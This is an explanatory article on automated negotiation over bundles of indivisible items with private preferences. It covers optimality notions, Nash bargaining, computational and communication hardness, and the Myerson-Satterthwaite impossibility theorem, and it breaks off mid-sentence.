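# Negotiating over bundles of items with private preferences: why optimal agreements are hard to reach

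## What are the agents negotiating over, and what makes an agreement optimal?

In automated negotiation, software agents working for different owners try to reach agreements. It is part of the study of multi-agent systems, in which several independent programs interact. Mohammad (2025), in *Tackling the Protocol Problem in Automated Negotiation*, lists supply chains, Wi-Fi channel assignment and permission management for connected devices among its recent applications.

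The agents usually negotiate over several things at once. For example, a buyer and a supplier fix quantity, price and delivery date in one contract, or two heirs divide a houseful of furniture. Each agent knows its own preferences but not the other's, so the two can sign a poor deal, or fail to agree, without noticing a deal that both would have preferred.

### Outcomes and private preferences

Suppose the agents have m issues to settle, each with a few possible values. An outcome assigns one value to every issue. *An Efficient Protocol for Negotiation over Combinatorial Domains with Incomplete Information* (Li, Vo and Kowalczyk, 2012) gives the example of a research group that has to agree on a standard PC. The processor is one issue and the operating system another, and a member may prefer Windows to Linux only if the machine has an Intel chip. If the group votes on the two issues separately,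 it may end up with a configuration nobody likes.

Dividing items is a special case in which each item is an issue. With two agents, each issue has two possible values (agent 1 gets the item, or agent 2 does), so m items make 2<sup>m</sup> outcomes, which soon become too many to list as m grows. Such an outcome is also called an allocation, and the set of items an agent receives is its bundle.

If the talks fail, each agent still gets something, even if only what it already owned. An agent's disagreement value is how much that is worth to it. An outcome is acceptable if every agent values it at least as much as its own disagreement value.

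Preferences are private when each agent knows how it ranks or values the outcomes but not how the others do. Much of the older theory assumed that agents knew each other's preferences. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), the founding paper of modern bargaining theory, gave each of its two bargainers "full knowledge of the tastes and preferences of the other". According to Mohammad, most recent work assumes either complete knowledge or none, although a real negotiator usually has partial knowledge. For example, a procurement manager knows that the supplier wants a higher price, and may remember from earlier orders that it likes large quantities only when the delivery date is late.

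### Rules of the talks and ways of playing them

A negotiation protocol is the set of rules for who may propose or answer what at which moment, and for when an agreement exists. A strategy is how an agent chooses its moves within those rules. *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) compares the protocol to the rules for moving pieces in chess, and the strategy to a player's way of deciding on the next move. In haggling, the protocol is that one side names a deal and the other accepts it, names another or leaves. A seller's strategy includes how high to open and how fast to come down.

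The difference matters because a system's designers can agree on a protocol in advance, but each owner writes its own agent and will write it to serve the owner. A protocol that leads to good deals only when agents behave generously is therefore of little use to the designers.

### Additive values, complements and k-additive values

The simplest assumption about an agent's values is that they are additive: a bundle S is worth the sum of what its items are worth separately,

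$$u(S)=\sum_{i\in S}u(\{i\}).$$

Most models in automated negotiation assume that a bundle is worth the sum of its items' separate values. In *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes in complex, interdependent issue negotiations*, Robu and Klein (2025) consider this assumption too simple for many real cases. For example, a manufacturer that needs two components for one product gains little from either alone. Such items are called complements because they are worth more together than the sum of their separate values.

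Between additive values and complete generality lie the k-additive ones, in which extra value arises only within groups of at most k items. Chevaleyre, Endriss and colleagues (2008), in *Multiagent resource allocation in k-additive domains*, write such values as

$$u(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S,\ |T|\le k}\alpha_T,$$

where α<sub>T</sub> is the extra value that comes from holding everything in T at once, over and above what the smaller groups inside T already bring. The number can be negative, as it would be for two items that do the same job. Their own example is an agent that gets 3 from item r<sub>1</sub> and loses 2 if it holds both r<sub>2</sub> and r<sub>3</sub>. Two numbers describe it completely, whereas a list of every bundle with a non-zero value needs five.

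An agent can find these numbers by starting with the smallest bundles and working up, subtracting from each bundle's value the numbers already found for the smaller bundles inside it. This always works, so any set of values is k-additive when k equals the number of items, but the form saves effort only when k is small. For 20 items with extra value in pairs at most, an agent needs up to 211 numbers, against 1,048,576 for a full list of bundles. For some preferences, the k-additive form is longer than a list that leaves out bundles worth 0. If an agent values every single item at 1 and every larger bundle at 0, that list contains only the single items, while the k-additive form needs a number for every non-empty bundle. Chevaleyre and colleagues still expect small k to be reasonable in many applications, since an agent will struggle to say what a large bundle adds beyond its parts.

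### An example with four items

Agent 1 owns items w and x, and agent 2 owns y and z. Agent 1 values w and x at 2 each and y and z at 1 each, and gains a further 8 if it has both y and z. Agent 2 is its mirror image: 2 each for y and z, 1 each for w and x, and a further 8 for having both w and x. In 2-additive form,

$$u_1=2w+2x+y+z+8yz,\qquad u_2=w+x+2y+2z+8wx,$$

where a letter counts as 1 if the agent in question holds that item and as 0 if it does not. The 8 in the first formula is what remains of agent 1's value for the pair y and z, which is 10, after subtracting 1 for each item. There is no money, and without a deal both keep what they have. That gives each of them 4.

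| Agent 1 holds | Agent 2 holds | Value to agent 1 | Value to agent 2 | Total value | Pareto-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w, x, y, z | nothing | 14 | 0 | 14 | yes |
| w, y, z | x | 12 | 1 | 13 | yes |
| x, y, z | w | 12 | 1 | 13 | yes |
| y, z | w, x | 10 | 10 | 20 | yes |
| w, x, y | z | 5 | 2 | 7 | no |
| w, x, z | y | 5 | 2 | 7 | no |
| w, x (no deal) | y, z | 4 | 4 | 8 | no |
| w, y | x, z | 3 | 3 | 6 | no |
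| w, z | x, y | 3 | 3 | 6 | no |
| x, y | w, z | 3 | 3 | 6 | no |
| x, z | w, y | 3 | 3 | 6 | no |
| w | x, y, z | 2 | 5 | 7 | no |
| x | w, y, z | 2 | 5 | 7 | no |
| y | w, x, z | 1 | 12 | 13 | yes |
| z | w, x, y | 1 | 12 | 13 | yes |
| nothing | w, x, y, z | 0 | 14 | 14 | yes |

The best deal is the full swap, which raises both agents from 4 to 10. Apart from no deal, it is the only acceptable outcome, since every other row leaves one agent below 4. Neither agent can work this out alone, because each knows only its own column of values.

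The two bonuses make trade worthwhile. Without them, the values would be additive, each item would already be with the agent that values it more, and the starting allocation would have the highest total of all 16 allocations.

### Four meanings of "optimal"

An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome is at least as good for every agent and better for at least one. In the table, an allocation worth 5 to agent 1 and 2 to agent 2 is not Pareto-optimal because the full swap is better for both. The allocation worth 12 to agent 1 and 1 to agent 2 is Pareto-optimal, though lopsided, because every alternative that is better for agent 2 is worse for agent 1. Seven of the 16 allocations are Pareto-optimal, with five distinct pairs of values: (14, 0), (12, 1), (10, 10), (1, 12) and (0, 14).

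The definition depends only on how each agent ranks the outcomes, so it does not matter whether agent 1 likes the swap two or ten times as much as its starting bundle. Li and colleagues even allow agents that cannot compare some outcomes.

Weak Pareto optimality is a less demanding condition, requiring only that no other outcome is strictly better for every agent. In this example, the same allocations meet both conditions, because both agents strictly prefer the swap to each of the nine allocations that are not Pareto-optimal. The two conditions would differ if agent 2 placed no value on w alone but kept its bonus for having w and x together. The allocation that leaves agent 2 with only w would then be worth 12 to agent 1 and 0 to agent 2. It would be weakly Pareto-optimal because no outcome is better for both agents, but it would not be Pareto-optimal because agent 1 could take w as well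 and reach 14 without making agent 2 worse off.

A more demanding standard is the highest total value, the largest sum of all agents' values. Endriss, Maudet and colleagues (2006), in *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources*, call it a very strong requirement. In the example the swap meets it, with a total of 20. An outcome with the highest total is always Pareto-optimal, since any outcome that helped one agent and hurt nobody would have a higher total still. (Zlotkin and Rosenschein write that neither kind of optimality need imply the other, which is right in one direction only: the allocation worth 14 and 0 is Pareto-optimal with a total of just 14.)

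A total adds up values from different agents, so it depends on the units each agent uses. If all of agent 1's values are tripled, its preferences stay the same, but giving it everything now totals 42, more than the swap's 40. Whether this matters depends on the application. If the values are sums of money, the units are common and the total is the overall profit. Endriss and colleagues think this measure suits electronic commerce, where agents have few obligations to each other. For an observation satellite that several owners have paid for jointly, they prefer to look at how well the worst-off agent does.

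Nash's solution doesn't depend on the units in which each agent's values are measured. It is the outcome with the largest product of the two agents' gains over their disagreement values. In the four-item example, that is again the swap, with (10 − 4) × (10 − 4) = 36. Tripling all of agent 1's values triples every product, so the swap still has the largest.

Nash derived the rule of maximizing the product of gains from a few conditions. No other available outcome can be better for both sides than the solution. If the two sides' positions are symmetric, they gain equally. Removing options that the bargainers did not choose does not change their choice. The proof starts by rescaling the gains so that the point with the largest product is (1, 1). No available point can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because some lottery between that point and (1, 1) would have a product above 1.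 All the available points therefore fit inside a larger, symmetric set whose outer edge runs through (1, 1). In that set, the first two conditions select (1, 1). By the third condition, (1, 1) is still the choice when the added points are removed. This argument requires that the bargainers can agree to a lottery between two outcomes, such as a coin toss.

Because the four-item example is so symmetric, the swap wins under every standard. Nash's own illustration, which also happens to be a negotiation over bundles, separates them. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Their values are additive, and they have no money. Weiß and Helmedag (2007), in *From Bilateral Barter to Money Exchange*, worked through the possible exchanges, among them these:

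| Bill gives | Jack gives | Bill's gain | Jack's gain | Total gain | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| book | pen, toy, knife | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| book, whip, bat | pen, toy, knife | 14 | 4 | 18 | 56 |
| book, whip, ball, bat | pen, toy, knife | 12 | 5 | 17 | 60 |
| book, whip, bat | pen, toy | 8 | 6 | 14 | 48 |

Nash's solution is the third row, where Bill gives Jack a ball that Bill values at 2 and Jack values at 1. This lowers the total gain, but Jack's gain rises from 4 to 5, which is proportionally more than Bill loses. Someone who cared most about the worse-off party would choose the fourth row, because no exchange gives both of them 7 or more. Money would remove much of the disagreement. The pair could make the trades with the highest total gain, 18, and settle up in cash so that each gained 9, for a product of 81.

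### Why Pareto optimality alone is easy

Nash's theory picks out an outcome but doesn't specify how the agents should reach it, a criticism that Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (2002) make of solutions of this type in *Using similarity criteria to make issue trade-offs in automated negotiations*. If the outcome only has to be Pareto optimal, though, reaching one takes almost no work. Agent 1 chooses the outcome it likes best, and if several tie for first place, agent 2 chooses among those.

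The result is always Pareto-optimal. If another outcome were at least as good for both agents and better for one, it would have to be equally good for agent 1, which already has its favourite, and better for agent 2. But then agent 2 would have chosen it.

Under this rule, agent 1 also has no reason to lie, and neither agent ever states a value. The only real drawback is that agent 1 has to find its favourite, which Robu and Klein point out can itself be hard when many issues affect one another. In the four-item example, agent 1 takes all four items without having to compute anything.

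Agent 2 would never sign, because it would go from 4 to 0. Under an equally trivial rule, where everyone keeps what they own, no agent loses, lies or reveals anything, but both stay at 4 when they could have had 10.

One way to combine the two is for agent 2 to list every outcome it finds acceptable and for agent 1 to pick its favourite from the list. With the four items, this leads the agents to swap. The choice is still Pareto-optimal, because any outcome at least as good for agent 2 would also be on the list. But agent 2 reveals a good deal about its preferences, and the procedure depends on agent 2 telling the truth. Nash's barter shows why, if tastes are private and Bill picks. If Jack honestly lists every exchange that does not hurt him, Bill takes the first row of the table and Jack gains nothing. If Jack pretends that he needs a gain of at least 4, Bill's best remaining option is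 the second row, and Jack gains 4. Lying is also risky, because if Jack claimed to need at least 9, the list would contain no exchange that Bill could accept.

An agreement may also have to be fair. One common fairness criterion is envy-freeness, which means that no agent would rather have another's bundle. In the four-item example, each agent envies the other before the swap but not after it. Agent 1, for instance, starts with a bundle it values at 4, while it values agent 2's at 10. If one side does the picking, the result may not be envy-free.

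The hard problem is meeting several of these demands at once, and Mohammad describes a scoring scheme for protocols that reflects this. One part multiplies scores for how often outcomes are acceptable, how often agents reach a deal when a mutually beneficial one exists, how close the deals come to Pareto optimality, how fair they are, and how much the agents gain in total. Another score measures how much an individual agent gains and how little it reveals. In the four-item example, letting agent 1 choose earns full marks for Pareto optimality but zero for acceptability, so the product is zero. For the usual protocol, in which agents take turns making offers, Mohammad finds hardly any strategy that combines reliable agreement, Pareto optimality and fairness while also being an equilibrium, meaning that no agent could do better by switching strategies.

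Researchers reached this combination in steps. *Rules of Encounter* (Rosenschein and Zlotkin, 1994) treated the design of conventions for negotiating computers as a subject of its own. According to Li and colleagues, its concession protocols let agents reach efficient agreements when they know each other's preferences and search every possible deal. Steven Brams and Alan Taylor later developed procedures for private preferences, but these gave optimal agreements only for additive values.

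Saha and Sen (2006), in *Negotiating efficient outcomes over multiple issues*, studied two agents with private preferences negotiating over several issues. They wanted agreements that were both Pareto-optimal and envy-free, reached without a mediator, a third party that questions the agents or proposes outcomes, because the two sides may not find one they both trust. Their next protocol, in *An Efficient Protocol for Negotiation over Multiple Indivisible Resources*, was for dividing several items that cannot be split. Li and colleagues also assumed private preferences but allowed any issues that depend on one another, and their protocol hides each agent's proposals from the other. They left the fairness of the resulting agreements to future research.

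## How much computing and communication does an optimal agreement require?

Agents can miss a good deal even when everyone is honest. Suppose for now that every agent truthfully answers any question about its preferences. The agents still have to search a very large set of outcomes and tell each other enough to know which one to pick.

The 2<sup>m</sup> possible allocations of m items between two agents become n<sup>m</sup> when there are n agents.

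| Items | Allocations, two agents | Allocations, three agents | Even splits, two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 81 | 6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 59,049 | 252 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 3.5 billion | 184,756 |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | about 12 quintillion | about 138 billion |

A problem with many possible outcomes can still be easy. If values are additive and the agents only want the highest total value, they can give each item to whoever values it most, as Aziz, Biró and colleagues (2016) point out in *Efficient Reallocation under Additive and Responsive Preferences*. For 40 items and two agents, that takes 40 comparisons. The problem becomes hard when each agent must also get enough value to accept the agreement.

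### Splitting items so that both agents get half

Suppose two agents have identical additive values, both know this, and neither will accept less than half of the total. If the items are worth 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4, one agent can take the 8 and the 7 and the other can take the rest, so that each gets 15. If the items are worth 9, 7, 5, 5 and 4, the total is still 30, but no split gives each agent 15. Whoever takes the 9 needs exactly 6 more, and no combination of the other items adds up to 6. The closest split is 14 and 16.

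The agents are solving the partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Any list of numbers can be turned into a negotiation of this kind by making each number the value of one item to both agents, so a fast method for the agents' problem would also be a fast method for partition. Partition is one of the NP-complete problems, a large family for which nobody knows a method whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the input. A fast method for one would give a fast method for all. The agents' problem is therefore NP-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as the problems in this family. *Communication Complexity of Discrete Fair Division* (Plaut and Roughgarden, 2017) uses this argument to show that fair division is hard to compute even for two agents with the same additive values.

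This example has no private information. Every allocation has a total value of 30, so one agent can gain only what the other loses, and every allocation is Pareto-optimal. The difficulty comes entirely from requiring each agent to get a value of at least 15.

### Checking whether a better deal exists

Agents that already own things always have one acceptable outcome, which is to keep them. Finding out whether any trade would help is also hard. Suppose agent 1 owns a painting worth 15 to it and 15.5 to agent 2. Agent 2 owns the five small items, worth 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 to either agent. Agent 1's holdings are then worth 15 to it, and agent 2's are worth 30 to it.

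If agent 1 keeps the painting, it can gain only by taking small items from agent 2, who then loses. If the painting goes to agent 2, agent 1 needs small items worth at least 15 in return, and agent 2 must keep small items worth at least 14.5 to get back to 30. The small items have whole-number values that add up to 30, so each agent must end up with small items worth exactly 15. Here agent 1 can trade the painting for the 8 and the 7, which leaves agent 1 at 15 and raises agent 2 to 30.5. If the small items were worth 9, 7, 5, 5 and 4, no subset would add up to 15, so the starting allocation would already be Pareto-optimal.

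So any method that can test an allocation for Pareto optimality can also solve partition. Aziz and colleagues use this construction to show that the test is coNP-complete for two agents with additive values, and they trace it to earlier work by Sylvain Bouveret and Jérôme Lang. The "co" means that "no" answers have short proofs. Naming a better allocation proves that an allocation is not Pareto-optimal, but nobody knows a general way to give a short proof that one is. De Keijzer, Bouveret and colleagues (2009) had already proved the test coNP-complete for additive values, without the limit to two agents, in *On the Complexity of Efficiency and Envy-Freeness in Fair Division*.

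Finding an outcome that is both acceptable and Pareto-optimal is at least as hard as testing one. Suppose a program could always find such an outcome quickly. To test an allocation, the agents would enter it as what they own now. If the program returned something that at least one agent preferred, the allocation was not Pareto-optimal, and otherwise it was. This is the catch in the procedure where agent 2 lists every outcome it finds acceptable and agent 1 picks its favourite. With four items the list is short, but with many items nobody knows a way to do the job that is fast in every case. (Planning a sequence of smaller trades that leads to the deal is a further hard problem.)

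Requiring fairness can make the problem harder. De Keijzer and colleagues also proved that deciding whether some allocation is both Pareto-optimal and envy-free is Σ<sup>p</sup><sub>2</sub>-complete. Researchers believe such problems would stay hard even for a machine that could solve any NP-complete problem in one step. *Fair and Efficient Allocations* (Bu and Tao, 2026) shows that the complexity depends on the number of agents. With two agents and additive values, the problem is only NP-complete, because an agent is free of envy exactly when its items are worth at least half of its total value for all the items. A trade that hurts nobody keeps both agents at half or more, so the agents can improve any envy-free allocation until it is also Pareto-optimal. With more agents, a trade can help one agent and make a bystander envious, and the problem becomes Σ<sup>p</sup><sub>2</sub>-complete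 even when the number of agents is fixed.

### When the computing is manageable

Partition is hard only when the numbers are large. If two agents rate 40 items on a whole-number scale from 0 to 10, no bundle is worth more than 400 to either, so there are at most 401 × 401 = 160,801 different pairs of values, although there are over a trillion allocations. Aziz and colleagues give a method that keeps track of the pairs instead of all the allocations. It starts with the pair (0, 0) and adds the items one at a time. For each item, it updates every pair on its list in two ways, once with agent 1 getting the item and once with agent 2 getting it, and keeps one allocation for each distinct pair that results. At the end, the agents discard every pair that leaves either of them below its disagreement value, and every pair for which another is better for one agent and at least as good for the other.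 Any remaining allocation is an optimal agreement.

Two other kinds of additive preferences are easy for any number of agents. In the first, every item has one of only two values, such as "useful" and "not useful". In the second, each agent values an item more than all the items it ranks lower put together. In the second case, the agents can draw an arrow from each item to every item that its owner likes at least as much. A better allocation exists exactly when some arrows form a loop with at least one strict preference in it. The agents reach a better allocation by giving the owner of each item in the loop the next item along the arrows.

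However, with an unlimited number of agents, testing for Pareto optimality remains hard even if each agent owns just two items, or if only three different values occur.

In practice, good software can often solve NP-hard problems of moderate size. Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, noted that programs could already find the best allocation for hundreds of items and thousands of bids. They considered communication the more severe bottleneck. A program needs the agents' values before it can search for the best allocation, and there may be far too many values to send.

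### Finding out whether any deal exists

We can measure communication separately by assuming the agents have unlimited computing power and counting only the bits they exchange. With additive values, they need to exchange little, because agent 1 can send one number per item and agent 2 can work out the rest. With complements, agent 1 might have to send a value for every bundle. The question is whether the agents could avoid this by asking only about the bundles that matter.

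Suppose the number of items m is even and each agent accepts every bundle with more than m/2 items and rejects every bundle with fewer. Each agent accepts some bundles of exactly m/2 items and rejects others, and only that agent knows which.

The four-item example has this form if each agent accepts only bundles worth more than the 4 it starts with. Agent 1 accepts any three items, since these are worth at least 5 to it, and rejects any single item. The only pair it accepts is y and z. Agent 2 also accepts any three items and rejects any single item, but the only pair it accepts is w and x.

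If either agent gets more than half of the items, the other gets fewer than half and refuses. Every possible deal is therefore an even split, and there are

$$N=\binom{m}{m/2}$$

of those. Each agent can write a private list of the even splits it would accept, and a deal exists exactly if some split is on both lists. In the four-item example both lists contain only the full swap.

In general, each list can be any set of splits. Checking whether two lists share a split is then the set disjointness problem from computer science, in which two parties each hold a subset of the same N elements and must find out whether the subsets overlap. In the worst case, they must exchange at least N bits.

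To prove this, let agent 1 accept exactly the splits on a list A and agent 2 accept exactly the rest, so that no deal exists. There are 2<sup>N</sup> such situations, one for each choice of A. Suppose that in two of them, built from different lists A and B, the agents would have exactly the same conversation. Each agent chooses its words based on its own list and what it has heard so far. So the agents would also have that conversation if agent 1 accepted the splits on A and agent 2 accepted those not on B, or if agent 1 accepted the splits on B and agent 2 accepted those not on A. In both cases they would again conclude that there is no deal. But A and B differ, so some split is on only one of them. If it is on A, both agents accept it in the first case, and if it is on B, both accept it in the second, so either way they have missed a deal. The 2<sup>N</sup> situations therefore need 2<sup>N</sup>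 different conversations, and telling that many apart takes at least N bits.

N is only 252 for 10 items, but it is 184,756 for 20 items and about 138 billion for 40. With 20 items, each offer takes 20 bits (one per item) and a yes or no reply takes one more, so agents who simply exchange offers need about 8,800 offers in the worst case to be sure whether a deal exists.

Plaut and Roughgarden prove a bound of this kind for two agents who each want a given share of the value of all the items. Here a bundle is worth 1 to an agent that accepts it and 0 to one that doesn't, so it makes no difference whether the agents demand half of the total value or one per cent of it. The agents still need a number of bits proportional to N even if they may choose their messages at random and give the wrong answer a third of the time.

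### The highest total value has to come with prices

Nisan and Segal studied agents that can pay each other and want the allocation with the highest total value. They proved that any conversation that reliably finds this allocation also reveals prices that support it, even if nobody mentions a price. Prices support an allocation if each agent likes its assigned bundle best at the prices it faces, and if no other allocation would bring in more money at those prices. The prices may differ between agents, and each bundle has its own price, which need not be the sum of its items' prices.

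Suppose an outsider hears the whole conversation between two agents and correctly concludes that allocation K is best. The outsider knows only which values fit what each agent has said. Since each agent speaks only from its own values, any values still possible for agent 1 can occur with any still possible for agent 2, and K must be best for every such combination. So for any other allocation, the most agent 1 could gain by switching to it is no larger than the least agent 2 could lose. The outsider can work out both limits from the conversation, and they serve as the prices.

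For some preferences, these prices have no slack. Given any values for agent 1, suppose agent 2 values each bundle at exactly what agent 1 would lose by giving it up when holding everything. In the four-item example, agent 1 values all four items at 14 and the three without y at 5, so agent 2 would value y at 9. Every allocation then has the same total value, 14. Because one agent's gain from any change equals the other's loss, the upper and lower limits on the prices coincide, and the conversation has to determine agent 1's value for every bundle.

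In the worst case, reaching an optimal agreement over L items requires communicating 2<sup>L</sup> − 1 prices, one for each nonempty bundle. For 30 items, that is more than a billion. With two agents, no conversation can do better in the worst case than having one agent send its complete table of values and the other pick the best allocation. Even someone who already knew the best allocation would have to announce all 2<sup>L</sup> − 1 prices to convince the agents that it was best.

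Settling for a good allocation instead of the best one helps only to a limited extent. Two agents can always secure at least half of the highest total by giving everything to whichever agent values the whole set more. In the four-item example, this yields 14 of a possible 20. To guarantee any larger fraction, they must exchange at least C(L, L/2) bits, as many as there are even splits. This is because, if bundles are worth either 0 or 1, the highest total is 2 when the agents' lists of acceptable splits overlap and 1 when they don't, so the agents can guarantee more than half only if they find a common split whenever one exists.

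Nisan and Segal put the communication required for 40 items at 16 gigabytes, or 164 years of continuous typing. Software agents can handle that much data far more easily than people can, but each additional pair of items multiplies the amount by almost four, and at 60 items it is about 15 million gigabytes.

With n agents, selling everything as one bundle secures at least 1/n of the highest total, and guaranteeing a larger fraction again takes a number of bits that grows exponentially with the number of items. This bound matters only when there are few agents compared with items. With many agents, simple methods do better than a single bundle. In one, each agent in turn names the bundle with the highest value relative to the square root of its size, and the highest bidder takes its bundle and leaves. With L items, this secures 1/√L of the highest total, a fraction that also shrinks towards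 zero as L grows.

### Preferences that take less explaining

These bounds apply to agents that might have any preferences whatever. If everyone knows in advance that the preferences have some simple structure, the conversation can be much shorter. A common restriction is diminishing returns, which means that an item never adds more to a large bundle than to a smaller bundle inside it. The results of Nisan and Segal and of Plaut and Roughgarden give these costs for two agents:

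| Preferences | Finding the highest total value | Finding a split worth at least half to each |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | m numbers | m numbers |
| Diminishing returns | at least C(m, m/2) − 1 numbers | m + 1 numbers and one bundle |
| Unrestricted | at least 2<sup>m</sup> − 1 numbers | bits in proportion to C(m, m/2) |

The short protocol for diminishing returns refines "I cut, you choose". Agent 1 looks for a way to divide the items so that it would be happy with either part. If it finds one, agent 2 picks the part it prefers. With diminishing returns, agent 2's values for the two parts add up to at least its value for the whole, so at least one part must be worth half the whole or more to it.

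If agent 1 finds no such division, then it accepts exactly one part of every possible division. It goes through the items in a fixed order and tells agent 2 how much value each item adds to the ones before it. The sum of these numbers over any bundle is at most the bundle's value to agent 1. For any division, the sums for the two parts add up to agent 1's value for all the items, so one of them is at least half of that value. Agent 1 must accept that part, so agent 2 can predict its answer to every division without asking.

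This protocol reduces communication but not computation. With additive values, agent 1 must still solve the partition problem to find two equally good parts. The protocol also doesn't extend to three or more agents, where communication becomes exponential even under diminishing returns.

Finding the highest total value exactly takes a lot of computing and communication under diminishing returns, but agents can get at least half of it with little of either. They take the items in a fixed order, each agent reports how much the next item would add to what it already has, and the item goes to the agent with the highest number. The problem is easier still when items are substitutes, meaning that a higher price for one item never makes an agent want less of another. Prices for single items are then enough, and agents can find them with a number of messages that grows only polynomially. If all items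 are identical, an exact answer takes L numbers, but for any fixed margin of error, a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of L is enough.

Of these classes, only the one with identical items allows complements, which were the reason for negotiating over bundles. The k-additive form also allows complements between different items, and when k is small, agent 1 can send its complete preferences as a fairly short list of numbers. This removes most of the communication problem but not the computing problem, because finding an acceptable Pareto-optimal deal is already NP-hard for additive preferences, a special case of k-additive ones. If the items fall into groups that don't affect one another, a mediator can also split the problem, which reduces both computation and communication.

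### Typical negotiations

A worst-case bound doesn't show how often the worst case occurs. Suppose each agent tosses a coin for each even split to decide whether to accept it. If agent 1 offers splits from its own list, agent 2 accepts each with probability one half, so they need two offers on average, whether there are 10 items or 40. The problem is also easy when one agent accepts only a few splits, because it can name them all. The hard cases are when both lists are long but share at most one split.

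Nisan and Segal also showed that, for some probability distributions of the agents' values, the expected communication is still exponential. This holds even for two agents whose values are drawn independently, if they want at least 99.5 per cent of the highest total value they could expect. Nisan and Segal constructed these distributions for the proof and don't claim that they are realistic. However, they also knew of no simulations that had handled more than about a dozen items. They advised anyone proposing a protocol to say for which preferences it works well.

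### What it costs to make honesty worthwhile

The discussion so far assumed that agents are honest. If agents can pay money, a system's designers can try to set payments so that each agent does best by being honest, but the agents then have to work out the payments as well as the outcome. Rubinstein, Saxena and colleagues (2021), in *Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness*, showed that working out both can take exponentially more communication than working out the outcome alone, even with two agents.

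In one example, Alice's preferences fit into a short message, while Bob holds a string of n bits. To find the outcome, Alice sends her message and Bob replies, which takes a number of bits proportional to log n. But to keep Alice honest, the payments for neighbouring outcomes must differ by an amount that depends on one of Bob's bits, and these differences double from one outcome to the next. Together the payments encode Bob's whole string, so computing them requires the agents to exchange a number of bits proportional to n. If n is a million, they need a few dozen bits for the outcome and on the order of a million for the payments.

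These payments make honesty the best choice for an agent if the others are honest. Rubinstein and colleagues also found cases where making honesty the best choice whatever the others do requires exponentially more communication.

The gaps are real, but the examples that show them are extreme because they depend on payments with a huge number of digits. Dobzinski and Ron (2021), in *The Communication Complexity of Payment Computation*, independently obtained a similar gap, and with three agents they found one that doesn't need such precise payments. When the goal is the highest total value, an arrangement that Nisan and Segal had already described needs much less communication. After the agents settle on an allocation, each reports how much that allocation is worth to it and receives the sum of the values the others reported, minus a fee that its own answers can't affect. If the agents can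 report their values in a reasonable number of digits, this multiplies the communication by at most the number of agents plus one.

Dobzinski and Ron also showed how to avoid the gap when agents care only about their average result. If the payments can be random and need to be right only on average, the extra communication is modest for a wide range of preferences. In the simplest case, a single number describes each agent's preferences, and the exact payment depends on what the outcome would have been for every lower number the agent might have reported. The agents can instead check one such number, picked at random, and scale the answer up.

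## Why would an agent hide or misstate its preferences?

Suppose the two agents in the four-item example send their values to a program that picks the allocation with the highest reported total, and no money changes hands. If both are honest, they swap, and each gets items worth 10 to it. But agent 1 can do better by reporting ten times its true values. The reported total is then 110 for the swap and 140 for giving agent 1 everything, so agent 1 gets all four items, which are worth 14 to it, and agent 2 gets nothing.

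Agent 2 can exaggerate too. If both agents multiply their reported values by ten, the program chooses the swap again, and each then has a reason to multiply by a hundred. The designers could instead let each agent refuse any outcome worth less than its disagreement value. Here, that is enough to stop agent 1 from gaining by exaggerating, because the swap is its best outcome among those agent 2 would accept. When several deals are acceptable to both, an agent may still gain from a lie like Jack's in Nash's barter example.

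Negotiators may also withhold their preferences. According to *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026), they do this because disclosing their interests can create value but also exposes them to exploitation. The paper gives this as one of two main reasons why real agreements fall short of the best ones. The other is that good deals are hard to find even with complete information.

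If the agents can use money, the payments that Nisan and Segal described remove the reason to lie, because each agent is paid an amount equal to the other's gain from the deal. In the four-item example, each agent would gain 6 from the swap and receive another 6 in cash. Each would then collect the whole gain of 12, so it would want the program to find the highest total. But the swap creates only 12 and the agents would collect 24 between them, so somebody else would have to pay the other 12.

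### One item and one price

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that cleverer rules cannot get rid of this bill entirely. They studied one seller, one buyer, one item and money. Each trader knows its own value for the item but knows only how likely the other's possible values are. They asked for a protocol that meets four requirements:

- Honesty is an equilibrium, so an agent that expects the other to be honest cannot gain by lying.
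- Neither agent expects to lose by taking part, whatever its own value is.
- No outsider adds money.
- The item changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does.

No such protocol exists if the two values are independent, each can fall anywhere in its own interval, and the intervals overlap.

The theorem covers every kind of haggling, including protocols in which nobody states a value. For any protocol, a trusted program could ask both agents for their values, play their equilibrium strategies for them and carry out the result. An agent that gained by lying to the program would also have gained by playing differently in the original protocol. So if any protocol met the requirements, one in which agents report honestly would too. A mediator therefore does not get around the theorem. Sarabando, Dias and Vetschera, in *Mediation with incomplete information*, also note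 that negotiators may distort what they tell a mediator.

To see why the requirements conflict, suppose each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agents trade whenever the buyer's value is higher. A seller with value s then sells with probability 1 − s. Consider a seller with value 0.40 that reports 0.41. It sells with probability 0.59 on the terms meant for a seller with value 0.41. Since giving up the item costs it 0.01 less, it expects to gain 0.0059 more than that other seller would. To keep it honest, the protocol has to give it at least that much extra for reporting 0.40. Adding up these steps from 1 down to s, a seller with value s must expect a gain of at least

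$$\int_s^1 (1-t)\,dt=\frac{(1-s)^2}{2}.$$

By the same argument, a buyer with value b must expect at least b²/2. Each agent's minimum averages 1/6 over all possible values, so the two together must expect at least 1/3. But trade creates only 1/6 on average, so an outsider would have to supply the other 1/6. Whenever both values come from the same interval, the smallest sufficient subsidy equals the expected gain from trade, as in the four-item example.

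Without a subsidy, the agents must give up some worthwhile trades. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that, with these uniform values, the gap between the buyer's value and the seller's must average at least 1/2 over the trades that take place. If the agents traded whenever the buyer's value was higher, the average gap would be only 1/3. Dropping the trades with the smallest gaps raises the average, which reaches 1/2 when the agents trade only if the gap is at least 1/4. The probability density of a gap x is 1 − x, so the expected gain is

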